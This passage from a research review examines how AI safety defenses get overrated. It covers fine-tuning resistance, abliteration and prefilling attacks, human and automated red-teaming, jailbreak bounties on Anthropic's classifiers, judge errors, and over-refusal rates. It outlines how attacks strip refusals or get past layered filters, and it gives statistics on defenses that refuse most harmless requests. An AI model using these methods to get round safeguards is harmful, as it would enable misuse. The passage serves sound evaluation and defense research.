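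In some of the other runs, the attacker got a harmful model that wasn't much use. Qwen3 with VAA finished at a harmfulness of 0.241, but its score on the general tests fell from 45.5% to 25.5%, not far from what guessing would give. Some defenses aim for this result: they let harmful fine-tuning proceed but try to make it ruin the model's other abilities. A test that measures only harmfulness would count these defenses as failing even when they worked as intended.

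These results are weaker evidence of overstatement than those for RepNoise and TAR. Zloczower and colleagues built the defended models themselves, and they adapted one defense from unlearning biology to preventing harmful answers in general, so some of the failures could come from errors in how they rebuilt the defenses. Also, some of the surveyed methods were meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on company servers, where the company controls the training. These methods weren't meant to stop an attacker who downloads the weights and trains for as long as they like. But longer training is an obvious test for a defense that its developers recommend for published weights.

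### Attacks without fine-tuning

Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two well-known alternatives on TAR and SEAM, a defense designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model. In prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In abliteration, the attacker finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it.

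Across several models and sets of harmful requests, they report that these attacks raised the attack success rate (ASR) from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Abliteration accounted for most of the increase. The table gives the ASR in percent for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of requests, without an attack and with abliteration.

| Version of the model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
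| No added defense | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

SEAM offered little protection. TAR did better, although its 29% on HarmBench without any attack doesn't match the paper's "below 10%". The paper's results for TAR under abliteration are also inconsistent, since another table gives 68% for AdvBench and 77% for HarmBench from what the paper describes as the same search.

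The figures are for a persistent attacker. Kuo and colleagues tried 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, which also gave the automated judge 96 chances to make a mistake. They also tested an attacker who picks one version in advance, using a separate set of requests. On BeaverTails, the success rate was then 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely more than the 5% without an attack. The higher figures are fair for an attacker who has the weights, but they don't describe what a single edited model would do.

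Prefilling is outside TAR's claim, because Tamirisa and colleagues said they weren't defending against attacks on the model's input. It's less clear whether the claim covers abliteration. Their threat model gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights and includes attacks that modify them directly, as abliteration does, but elsewhere in the paper they limit the claim to fine-tuning. A developer who relied on the threat model would have expected protection against abliteration, which the narrower claim doesn't offer.

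Kuo and colleagues also trained their own copies of both defenses, using shorter simulated attacks for TAR than the original did. They trained TAR to preserve refusals, a use for which the original paper claimed much less than for restricting knowledge of weapons. In the original paper, the refusal version had an average ASR of 63.9% after fine-tuning attacks, compared with 72.5% for ordinary safety training. The new results are therefore weak evidence about TAR's main claim, and they come from a team that was proposing its own defense.

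### Limits, costs and filtered training data

The papers introducing these defenses disclosed several of the weaknesses that later tests exploited. The RepNoise paper, for example, states that fine-tuning at a high learning rate could still break the defense, but Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within the range it was supposed to handle.

A defense that eventually fails can still make an attack more expensive. Qi and colleagues accept that TAR does this for some ways of fine-tuning, and that RepNoise and TAR may raise costs for some attackers. An attack that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p runs on average, so a defense that stops four runs in five multiplies the cost by five. That might discourage someone with little money or skill, but the runs tested were short and the models fairly small, and one successful attacker can put the altered model online for everyone else.

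Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as manufacturers of safes do. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for a model would specify what kinds of changes to the weights, how much training and how many attempts the defense can withstand. They also see value in a defense that only prevents well-meaning users from accidentally removing a model's safety training when they fine-tune it.

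The other approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. This nearly meets the strict definition of unlearning because the model never learns from the text the filter catches. An attacker has to supply the missing facts, since ten unrelated examples can't bring them back.

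In the researchers' own tests, the filtered models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about biological threats. The researchers report that this was more than ten times better than existing methods that alter a finished model, with no visible loss of other abilities. They also report that the models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt or a search tool retrieved it, which no amount of filtering would fix. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it can't protect a model that already exists.

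These results are also author-reported, and the researchers chose the 10,000-step budget. But their attack trained the filtered model directly on the missing subject, which is a much harder test than asking it multiple-choice questions.

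## Missing human red-teaming

Most of the attacks described so far were automated. People attack differently because they can hold a conversation, work out what caused a refusal, drop an approach that isn't working, and look for faults in parts of the system that nobody asked them to test. A defense tested only against automated attacks may therefore be weak against a human attacker.

### People against six automated attacks

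*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) provided an early measurement of the difference. The researchers, mostly at the data company Scale AI, asked experienced red-teamers to attack four defenses, all applied to the same small Llama 3 model. Two of the defenses, RR and Cygnet, came from the paper that introduced Circuit Breakers. The other two were LAT, which trains a model to stay safe when something disturbs its internal activity, and DERTA, which trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer.

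At least six people tried to break each defense through a chat window, without access to the model's internals. They attempted 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 30 minutes per person for each request. If an attempt fell short, a second or third person sometimes started over. A jailbreak counted only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o classified the answer as harmful.

The table gives the ASR in percent. The middle column counts a request as broken if any of six automated attacks broke it.

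| Defense | People | Six automated attacks combined | Best single automated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7 | 8.3 | 5.4 |
| LAT | 75.4 | 10.0 | 5.8 |
| DERTA | 87.9 | 68.3 | 35.0 |
| Cygnet | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Li and colleagues didn't run the automated attacks on Cygnet. Its 0% attack success rates come from the Circuit Breakers paper, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The results for RR and LAT are the most informative, because a team that ran all six automated attacks would have reported success rates of 10% or less for defenses that people broke more than half the time. Successful human jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defense.

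But the people could also carry on a conversation, while the programs each sent a single message. About 92% of the people's successful jailbreaks on HarmBench took more than one turn, so a program that could converse might have closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues knew of one but left it out because its code wasn't yet public, and they warn against reading their results as proof that people are better attackers. Still, a chatbot's users can send a second message, so testing a defense only against single messages leaves out an obvious attack.

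The red-teamers also attacked a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, using 43 biology questions that required written answers. After 240 hours, their success rate was 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined. They found the task harder than HarmBench, and Li and colleagues suspect that it requires training in biology, which these red-teamers lacked.

### Automated attackers since 2024

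Automated attackers have improved a lot. In the 2025 competition run by Nasr and colleagues, people collectively still did better than the automated search. By July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that an automated attacker it had trained did better than people.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes a model of the same name that learned prompt injection by attacking a varied group of defender models, which were learning to resist it at the same time. The training took about as much computing power as OpenAI had recently used for reinforcement learning on its commercial models. To compare GPT-Red with people, the researchers took scenarios from a public competition held in late 2025 and replaced the human-written attacks with new ones that models wrote against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5, an ordinary model, succeeded about as often on average as people had, even without access to the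 target. It did better when it could test drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did much better than the human red-teamers.

This is a developer's report on its own system, and the scenarios fixed the attacker's goal and where the text would go. An average also can't show whether a person found an attack in a scenario where GPT-Red found none. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't consider. For a fixed scenario, though, an author who can't afford to hire anyone can now learn a lot by prompting a strong general-purpose model.

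The results for GPT-5.6 don't show what skilled people would achieve if they attacked that model directly. GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time in scenarios that GPT-5.6 hadn't seen during training, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 partly on GPT-Red's attacks. The attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition all failed against GPT-5.6 too, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. People had written those attacks against older models, so they were a static test set for GPT-5.6.

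### Why papers leave people out

Li and colleagues say that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, and they think this may be why most defense papers omit it. Skilled red-teamers are also scarce. Most of those in the study had tested at least three leading language models before their release, and few university groups could recruit a team like that.

Collecting harmful answers also raises legal and ethical problems. Li and colleagues had lawyers check their data against US export controls, and removed the models' answers and many jailbreaks about biology, chemistry and hacking before publishing the rest. They also needed the developer's permission to attack Cygnet. University researchers may need approval from an ethics board.

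Human red-teaming results are hard to reproduce because people differ in skill and learn as they go. Some of Li's red-teamers worked on several of the defenses, so what they learned from one probably helped with the next. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) claims that its own automated method found more failures than manual testing on one open model and was more reproducible. Publishing the successful conversations lets other researchers rerun them, but only as a fixed list.

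### Authors, hired experts and competitors

In a paper, "human red-teaming" may mean that the authors tried to break their own system, hired experts, or held a competition with prizes, and these provide quite different evidence.

Authors know how their defense works and can start attacking it at once, so their attempts are useful for finding faults to fix. But they will probably think first of the attacks they had in mind when they built it.

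Hired experts bring experience from other systems, and the developer can give them documents and access that it wouldn't give the public. Government institutes and specialist companies do some of this red-teaming. But the teams are usually small, and hourly pay doesn't reward anyone for finding the weaknesses that are hardest to find.

A competition attracts many more approaches and pays for successful attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one on the Gray Swan Arena platform in which 464 people attacked 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of 67,634 submissions (about 13%). Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it, so this isn't the success rate per attempt. Competitors also choose which models to focus on, so a model that few of them attack may look strong.

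Competitions are now fairly regular. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has held prompt injection rounds with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government center and several leading developers since late 2025, and had held five in 2026 by August. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest on the same platform, which adds successful submissions to public benchmarks. New rounds are still necessary because developers can train on old submissions.

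### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic invited outsiders to attack one of its defenses, Constitutional Classifiers, and has published an unusually full record of what happened. The classifiers are filters meant to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To train them, the company writes a list of permitted and forbidden content and has a language model generate examples of both. In the original design, one filter reads the user's message, and another reads the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off.

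In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers about many steps, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous.

For the first bounty, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs such programs. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part over two months. Participants tried to get ten questions answered. They were given a description of the system's design and could earn up to $15,000 per report. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high for harmful detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the program, people could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Sharma and colleagues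 estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic paid out $95,000, but none of the 113 reports answered all ten questions.

The system that resisted these attacks was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have released it. Sharma and colleagues then built a practical version, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. In their automated tests, jailbreaks succeeded against it 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filters. At this stage, the evidence from human attackers covered only the prototype, so the claim about the practical version depended on automated tests.

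One report in the bounty seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it against the filter, but a real attacker wouldn't have cared which component failed. An automated attack on the filter alone would have missed the fault.

In February 2025, Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and let anyone try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page about the project, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

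Anthropic could still say that a universal jailbreak was hard to find, but not that nobody could find one. Anthropic points out that the demonstration made the attackers' job easier, because an automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough and nobody patched the filters during the week. Both points are fair, but a real attacker could keep trying for longer than a week.

In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested the general idea of layering filters by building their own version from openly available models. Existing attacks never succeeded against it on a set of questions about weapons, but an attack they designed to get past the layers succeeded 71% of the time. That attack relied on knowing which layer had stopped each failed attempt, which a company can conceal. Commercial filters may also be stronger than the ones they built.

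*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports later bounties on the original design and three successors. The first successor reads each reply together with the message that prompted it. The second adds a filter that uses little compute and passes suspicious conversations to a better one. The third uses the guarded model's internal activity as that initial filter. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

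| System | Queries from red-teamers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| First successor | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Second successor | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| Third successor | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks against the original design got answers to all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the third successor in an estimated 1,736 hours. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, so human red-teamers had finally tested a system that was practical to use.

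The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table because the counts are so small. If jailbreaks turned up at random, 198,000 queries would produce one or none about 48% of the time at the second successor's rate and about 12% of the time at the original design's rate. Anthropic also changed four of the questions along the way and revised the rewards, raising the top payment to $35,000.

These differences matter less than a footnote in the paper about the second successor. Participants in its bounty also found no universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty then found several, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The paper gives no result from such experts for the third successor, so its clean bounty record doesn't show that it would withstand the best attackers.

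Later in 2026, a pseudonymous researcher claimed to have bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards soon after its release, according to @IT's *Claude Fable 5が早速脱獄される ある研究者が検証結果を公開* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report. Anthropic hadn't commented on the details. The report concerns Anthropic's wider protections and doesn't mention the Constitutional Classifiers, so it provides little evidence about them.

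A better-documented problem is that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were not always on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes an admission in Anthropic's own risk report that the filters were off for those chats over 11 months. This problem didn't involve jailbreaks, and red-teaming the filters would not have revealed it. Monitoring real use can also find misuse that tests miss. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* that having Claude assess its own conversations has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods hadn't identified.

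### Reading a test that found nothing

The definition of success can decide the result. The first bounty found no universal jailbreak, but even the most resistant of its ten questions was answered in four reports, and the easiest in more than thirty. If success had meant getting an answer to any one question, there would have been successful jailbreaks for all ten. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by Anthropic's choice, because a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. However, Sharma and colleagues found that many of the best-scoring answers were long or only loosely related to the harmful question, and exploited the grading more than the filter.

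Total hours can mislead too. The bounty and the public demonstration took roughly similar amounts of time, yet only the demonstration produced a universal jailbreak. The two tests used different systems and questions, and the demonstration's grader also gave participants feedback as they worked. Incentives also affect how thoroughly people test a defense. The first bounty paid for an answer with half the detail of one from an unguarded model, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. Cunningham and colleagues later added a bonus for more detailed answers.

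Suppose two companies each announce that 1,000 hours of red-teaming found no jailbreak. The first gave 200 newcomers five hours each, told them nothing about the defense, paid them a flat fee and counted a jailbreak only if a single prompt got answers to all ten questions. The second gave 20 experienced people 50 hours each, showed them the design, gave them immediate feedback and offered a large prize for an answer to even one question. The single high-risk jailbreak against Anthropic's third successor took 30 hours to find. If the companies' systems have a weakness that hard to find, almost nobody in the first group would work long enough to find it.

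To put invented numbers on this, say that a reader thinks beforehand that each system has an even chance of having a jailbreak that its test would count. If the first test had a 10% chance of finding an existing jailbreak, the probability that one exists after the test found nothing is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

The test has barely changed the reader's mind. If the second test had a 90% chance, the probability falls to

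(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

The second company has also ruled out more, because its test would have counted an answer to a single question.

A developer can estimate how likely red-teamers are to find a weakness by having them also attack a system with a known one, the kind of positive control that Kaur recommends. Anthropic's bounties partly do this. Participants under similar rules found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in the original design, which shows they could find such weaknesses when they existed, but they submitted more than three times as many queries to that system as to the third successor.

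## Scoring and comparisons that favor the defense

A tester can run a strong attack and still overrate a defense, because the result also depends on how they score the outcomes and what they compare the defense with.

### Credit for the model's own refusals

A chatbot behind a filter has usually had its own safety training, so either the filter or the model can refuse a harmful request. Papers normally report one attack success rate (ASR) for the two together, and readers credit the filter with the result.

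Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted filter blocks and model refusals separately. A filter that blocks a request returns a fixed message, and the model never sees the request. The researchers counted exact copies of that message, then used an automated judge to count refusals among the remaining responses. Anyone who stored the responses from an old test can do the same without new queries.

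WildGuard, a filter that reads only text, was placed in front of two small models that accept text and images, InternVL3 and Pixtral. In one setting, the attacker sent a plainly written harmful request as an image. In the other two, the attacker disguised the request as a programming exercise or a logic problem. Each test used 100 requests.

| What the filter read | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share of refusals |
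|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 36 or 91 | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

The case in the last row can't happen in real use, because the attacker never sends the original request. It can happen in a test because benchmarks store both the original request and the disguised version. Many defenses have an internal slot for "the user's query", and the tester has to choose which version to put there. Either way, the model receives the same attack at the start.

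The next table shows how much this choice matters. It gives the ASR in percent for InternVL3 with the programming disguise.

| Defense | No defense | Slot holds the disguised request | Slot holds the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 57 | 48 | 1 |
| ECSO | 50 | 48 | 12 |
| SemanticSmooth | 57 | 2 | 3 |

ECSO has the model answer, then prompts it to check whether the answer is harmful. If the check flags the answer, the model describes the attached image and answers again from the description. ECSO does nothing without an image, so its test included an unrelated one, which is why its undefended rate differs. Across both models and both disguises, ECSO appeared to cut the ASR by 8 to 38 points when it read the original request. When it read what the attacker had sent, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a 4-point rise, and none of the four changes was statistically significant.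 WildGuard's benefit shrank from 38–59 points to 9–20.

SemanticSmooth was unaffected because it rewords the attack several times and chooses among the answers by majority vote. Its slot only influences which answer it chooses.

Zhang and colleagues changed one step of ECSO at a time and found that most of the gain from reading the original request came in the last step, where the model writes its new answer. They had predicted that most of it would come when ECSO judged whether the answer was harmful. With the original request in the last step, the model was answering a plainly harmful question instead of a disguised one. Changing this step alone cut the ASR from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. With the logic disguise, no single step had a significant effect.

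The mistake is easy to make because ECSO's reference code has only one field for the prompt, so a tester who copies it faithfully can supply the original request without noticing. But Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other testing programs and a popular benchmark and found no published result that this mistake had inflated, so they describe a hazard in the software rather than a widespread error.

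The choice of model can also make a good filter look nearly useless. GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that reads images, blocked 98 or 99 of the 100 requests sent as images. On Pixtral, it cut the ASR from 60% to 2%. On InternVL3, which refused most of these requests without a filter, it cut the ASR only from 8% to 0%. WildGuard blocked none of them, yet InternVL3 with WildGuard had an ASR of just 7%. A developer who chose WildGuard because of that 7% and used it with Pixtral would have had an ASR of 59%.

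### Average leakage and the most exposed person

The TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, which hid two attacks that worked. An average over people can similarly hide someone the defense doesn't protect at all.

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) studies defenses against membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the model was trained on a clinic's files, for example, the attacker could learn that someone was a patient there. Researchers usually report the share of training records that the attacker identifies while wrongly flagging only a small share of other records, such as 0.1%, as training data.

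On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, an attack on an undefended model identified 4% of the training images at that error rate. Aerni and colleagues then used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the collection, to measure the risk to each image separately. The same attack identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time.

They also describe an absurd defense that passes the usual test. It reveals whether one particular person is in the data and nothing about anyone else. With 50,000 records, that person adds only a few thousandths of a percentage point to the attacker's average success. Adding more people makes the defense look better, although the exposed person is no safer. The average can never be higher than the leakage for the most exposed person, so any error from using it to estimate the worst case always favors the defense.

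Training thousands of models for every defense would take too much compute, so Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models per defense and added 500 "canaries", records chosen to resemble the most exposed ones. For most defenses, the canaries were photographs with random wrong labels, which a model can learn only by memorizing them. Across five defenses, the attacks identified between 2 and more than 50 times as many canaries as ordinary images.

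One of the five, DFKD, trains its final model only on synthetic images, so that model never sees the private data. It looked like one of the most private defenses on average, but the attack identified 72.2% of its canaries, the second-worst result. Aerni and colleagues used a standard attack on DFKD, so this result came from measuring different records. They also designed stronger attacks for two of the other defenses, and those attacks account for part of the increase.

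Canaries could make a defense look too weak if they are more exposed than any real record. On the undefended model, though, they were about as exposed as the most exposed real image. Aerni and colleagues also found mislabeled images with near-duplicates in CIFAR-10. Another defense, SELENA, protects such images worst, and its developers had thought training data was unlikely to contain them.

The original evaluations also compared the new defenses with a poor version of DP-SGD, the standard method. DP-SGD limits how much each record can influence each step of training and adds random noise. Enough noise provides a mathematical guarantee of privacy but makes the model much less accurate. None of the evaluations included a DP-SGD model that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10, so the new defenses seemed to offer far better accuracy.

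Aerni and colleagues used newer training techniques and much less noise to produce versions of DP-SGD that were 88% and 91% accurate. With so little noise, DP-SGD's privacy guarantees were meaningless, but the five defenses had no guarantees either. Defenses with accuracy similar to the 91% version leaked at least 5.5 times as much. The most private of the five, HAMP, leaked ten times as much as the 88% version and was slightly less accurate.

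Two of the defenses were 92–93% accurate, better than either version of DP-SGD. But DP-SGD also gave poor protection when Aerni and colleagues raised its accuracy to about 92%, so high accuracy on CIFAR-10 may require memorizing unusual images. They tested only this dataset, and the ranking could differ on others.

### When the judge's mistakes depend on the system

A judge's false positives (failures it counts as successes) make a defense look weaker, and its false negatives (successes it misses) make the defense look stronger. If TPR and FPR, the judge's rates in the formula from Chouldechova and colleagues, are the same with and without the defense, then on average

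measured fall in ASR = (TPR − FPR) × true fall in ASR

If a judge has the same error rates on both systems, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. That factor is at most 1, so the judge's errors make a helpful defense look less helpful than it is.

*SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defense for models that accept audio, includes the figures needed for this calculation. People labeled 500 responses without knowing which defense had produced them or what the automated judge had decided. They labeled 186 responses unsafe, and the judge flagged 183 of those, along with 43 of the 314 safe ones. With a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 14%, a true fall of 40 points in the rate of unsafe responses would appear as about 34. The paper concludes that its results understate the defense. That is right if the judge was equally accurate with and without the defense,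 but the combined figures can't show whether it was.

An automated judge can exaggerate a system's advantage by wrongly marking more of a competitor's answers as unsafe. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found an example in a 2024 paper by Guan and colleagues, which compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 gave unsafe answers to 12.5% of the requests and Claude to 21.1%. When people checked the answers, the rates were about 8% and 10%. The gap fell from 8.6 points to 2 and was no longer statistically significant. Beyer and colleagues estimated the automated figures from a chart, and they say larger internal tests still support the original paper's overall findings.

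Judges can also differ in what they count as success. Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges score more than five million responses, and the ASRs differed by up to 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. Zhang and colleagues had four judges score the same responses to requests disguised as programming exercises, and the ASRs differed by a factor of two to four. The scores differed on responses that had the structure of a harmful answer but not the harmful details. All four judges gave the same one of the two test conditions the lower rate, so the comparison was more reliable than the rates.

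*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on thousands of responses to attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. But the sample included only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals that are easy to classify. The result therefore doesn't show that judges are close to chance on ordinary responses, and it provides little evidence about how often they miss harmful ones.

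The study shows how false positives can inflate an attack's success rate (ASR). The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies as harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. Without this correction, the target model would have looked much less safe than it was.

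Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defense should check about 100 responses by hand. The sample should come from both the defended and undefended systems, and include some responses the judge passed as safe and some it flagged. Authors have more reason to do this when their defense scores badly than when it scores well.

### Refusals of harmless requests

A defense can lower the ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Beyer and colleagues found that few defense papers properly measure refusals of harmless requests. Many report only general ability tests, which may contain few requests that sound dangerous. Leaving out these refusals always favors the defense. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, acknowledges that it can't measure them because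 it has no set of harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of harmless requests the model refused, for both ECSO and SAGE. SAGE instructs the model to check every request for harm before answering. Each cell in the table gives the two percentages in that order. Every request came with an unrelated image, and ECSO read only what the attacker had sent.

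| Model | No defense | ECSO | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 / 21 | 34 / 28 | 2 / 74 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46 / 20 | 37 / 15 | 0 / 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 / 63 | 19 / 62 | 3 / 23 |

SAGE has by far the lowest ASR on all three models. On the first two, it also refuses most harmless requests, so few people would want to use the defended model. On Claude, it lowers both the ASR and the refusal rate on harmless requests. Undefended Claude's high refusal rate comes mostly from the unrelated image, since Claude refused only 3% of the same harmless requests without one. A reader who saw only SAGE's 23% refusal rate would wrongly blame the defense for it, so papers need to report both rates for the undefended model too.

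If defenses are adjustable, an author can hold their effect on usefulness fixed and compare how well they protect. For example, Aerni and colleagues tuned every defense to at least 88% accuracy before comparing leakage. Someone testing a filter could similarly set each competing filter to refuse 1% of harmless requests, then report the attack success rate for each. Testing harmless requests also takes little compute, because each request needs only one response and no search for an attack.

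The choice of harmless requests can reverse which defense scores better. Zhang and colleagues tested WildGuard and another filter, Llama Guard 3, on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, 100 harmless requests chosen to be difficult, and 100 ordinary harmless requests.

| Filter | Harmful requests blocked | Difficult harmless requests blocked | Ordinary harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
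| WildGuard | 100 | 78 | 13 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 81 | 10 | 1 |

A simple score is the harmful requests blocked minus the harmless ones blocked. Llama Guard scores 71 to WildGuard's 22 when the test uses the difficult requests, but WildGuard leads 87 to 80 when it uses the ordinary ones. The difficult requests exaggerate how often most users would have a harmless request blocked. Some collections also include ambiguous requests, such as one for a sample phishing email to learn the warning signs. A developer may want the model to refuse that request, and counting the refusal as a mistake would then understate how well the defense works.

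The single score also gives harmful and harmless requests equal weight, although harmless ones are usually far more common. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. At the rates for ordinary requests, WildGuard would stop all 10 harmful requests in every 10,000 but also block about 1,300 harmless ones. Llama Guard would stop about 8 harmful requests and block about 100 harmless ones. Whether stopping two more harmful requests is worth about 1,200 more refusals depends on what the requests are for, so authors should publish the rates for harmful and harmless requests separately so that readers can decide.

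## Whether authorship itself causes the overstatement

Later testers have often broken defenses that looked strong in their authors' own tests, but that doesn't show that authorship caused the overstatement. Someone with no stake in the defense might have missed the same attacks with the same skill and the same few days. A defense needs an outside tester if authorship is the cause. But if the cause is a lack of skill or time, an outsider who also lacks them won't help, and an author who has both may be enough.

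### Six explanations

Each of the six explanations predicts something different.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Authors want a good result | Authors attack rival defenses harder than their own |
| Authors are better at building than at attacking | Authors miss attacks on other people's defenses too, and ready-made strong attacks close much of the gap |
| Authors spend their effort on the defense first | The gap shrinks as more effort goes into attacks, whoever makes that effort |
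| Only defenses that pass their authors' tests get published | Published results are too good even if authors test as well as outsiders do |
| Attacks improved later | The attacks available at the time, run properly, give the author's original result |
| Critics choose easy targets | Broad surveys find smaller gaps than papers about a single broken defense |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. The effect of publication is the easiest to overlook, because it can produce a large gap without anyone testing badly. Suppose 100 teams each build a defense, and 20 of the defenses are strong and 80 are weak. Each team's own test exposes a weak defense 70% of the time, and teams drop any defense that fails. They drop 56 weak defenses and publish the other 24 along with the 20 strong ones, so more than half of the published defenses are weak.

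An outsider now tests all 44 published defenses. This test also exposes 70% of weak defenses, but it uses different attacks, so its misses are unrelated to the authors' misses. The outsider breaks about 17 of the 24 weak defenses. The outsider and the authors are equally good testers, but the outsider looks much better because the 56 weak defenses that the authors caught were never published.

### What the re-tests of AI defenses rule out

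Better attacks explain only part of the gap. Schwinn and Geisler, Qi and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues all found serious weaknesses by changing settings or recombining known techniques, which the original authors could have done at the time. Nasr and colleagues have a weaker case against some authors, because their automated search relied on capable language models that developers of the older defenses in the study did not have.

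Critics' choice of targets can't explain why the errors nearly always favor the defense. Croce and Hein attacked a broad set of image models in the same way, and nearly all were less accurate under attack than their authors had reported. But most of the gaps were small, much smaller than a reader would expect from only the papers about large failures.

The one exception in that survey, a model whose authors had attacked it unusually hard, is evidence that authors can test their own work accurately. But Croce and Hein used about as much computing power on average as the original tests did, so the gap is probably due more to a lack of skill at attacking than to a lack of computing power.

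The effect of wanting a good result is harder to test for. The paper on Sabre, the image defense with the buggy test, accepted a result that was too good to be true. But other authors have published results that hurt their own case. Tamirisa and colleagues included the fine-tuning attacks that largely broke TAR, and *RAISED* declined to claim that its defense resisted an adaptive attack that had failed to learn anything. If wanting a good result biases authors like these, it probably affects what they double-check and what they put in the abstract, since they didn't hide the bad results.

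The direction of the errors isn't good evidence of bias either. Most programming mistakes in an attack make it fail, and a failed attack makes the defense look strong. A neutral tester who made the same mistakes would also overrate the defense. An author's bias is easier to detect in fields where a careless mistake is about as likely to hurt the author's method as to help it.

### Authors who rank their own methods

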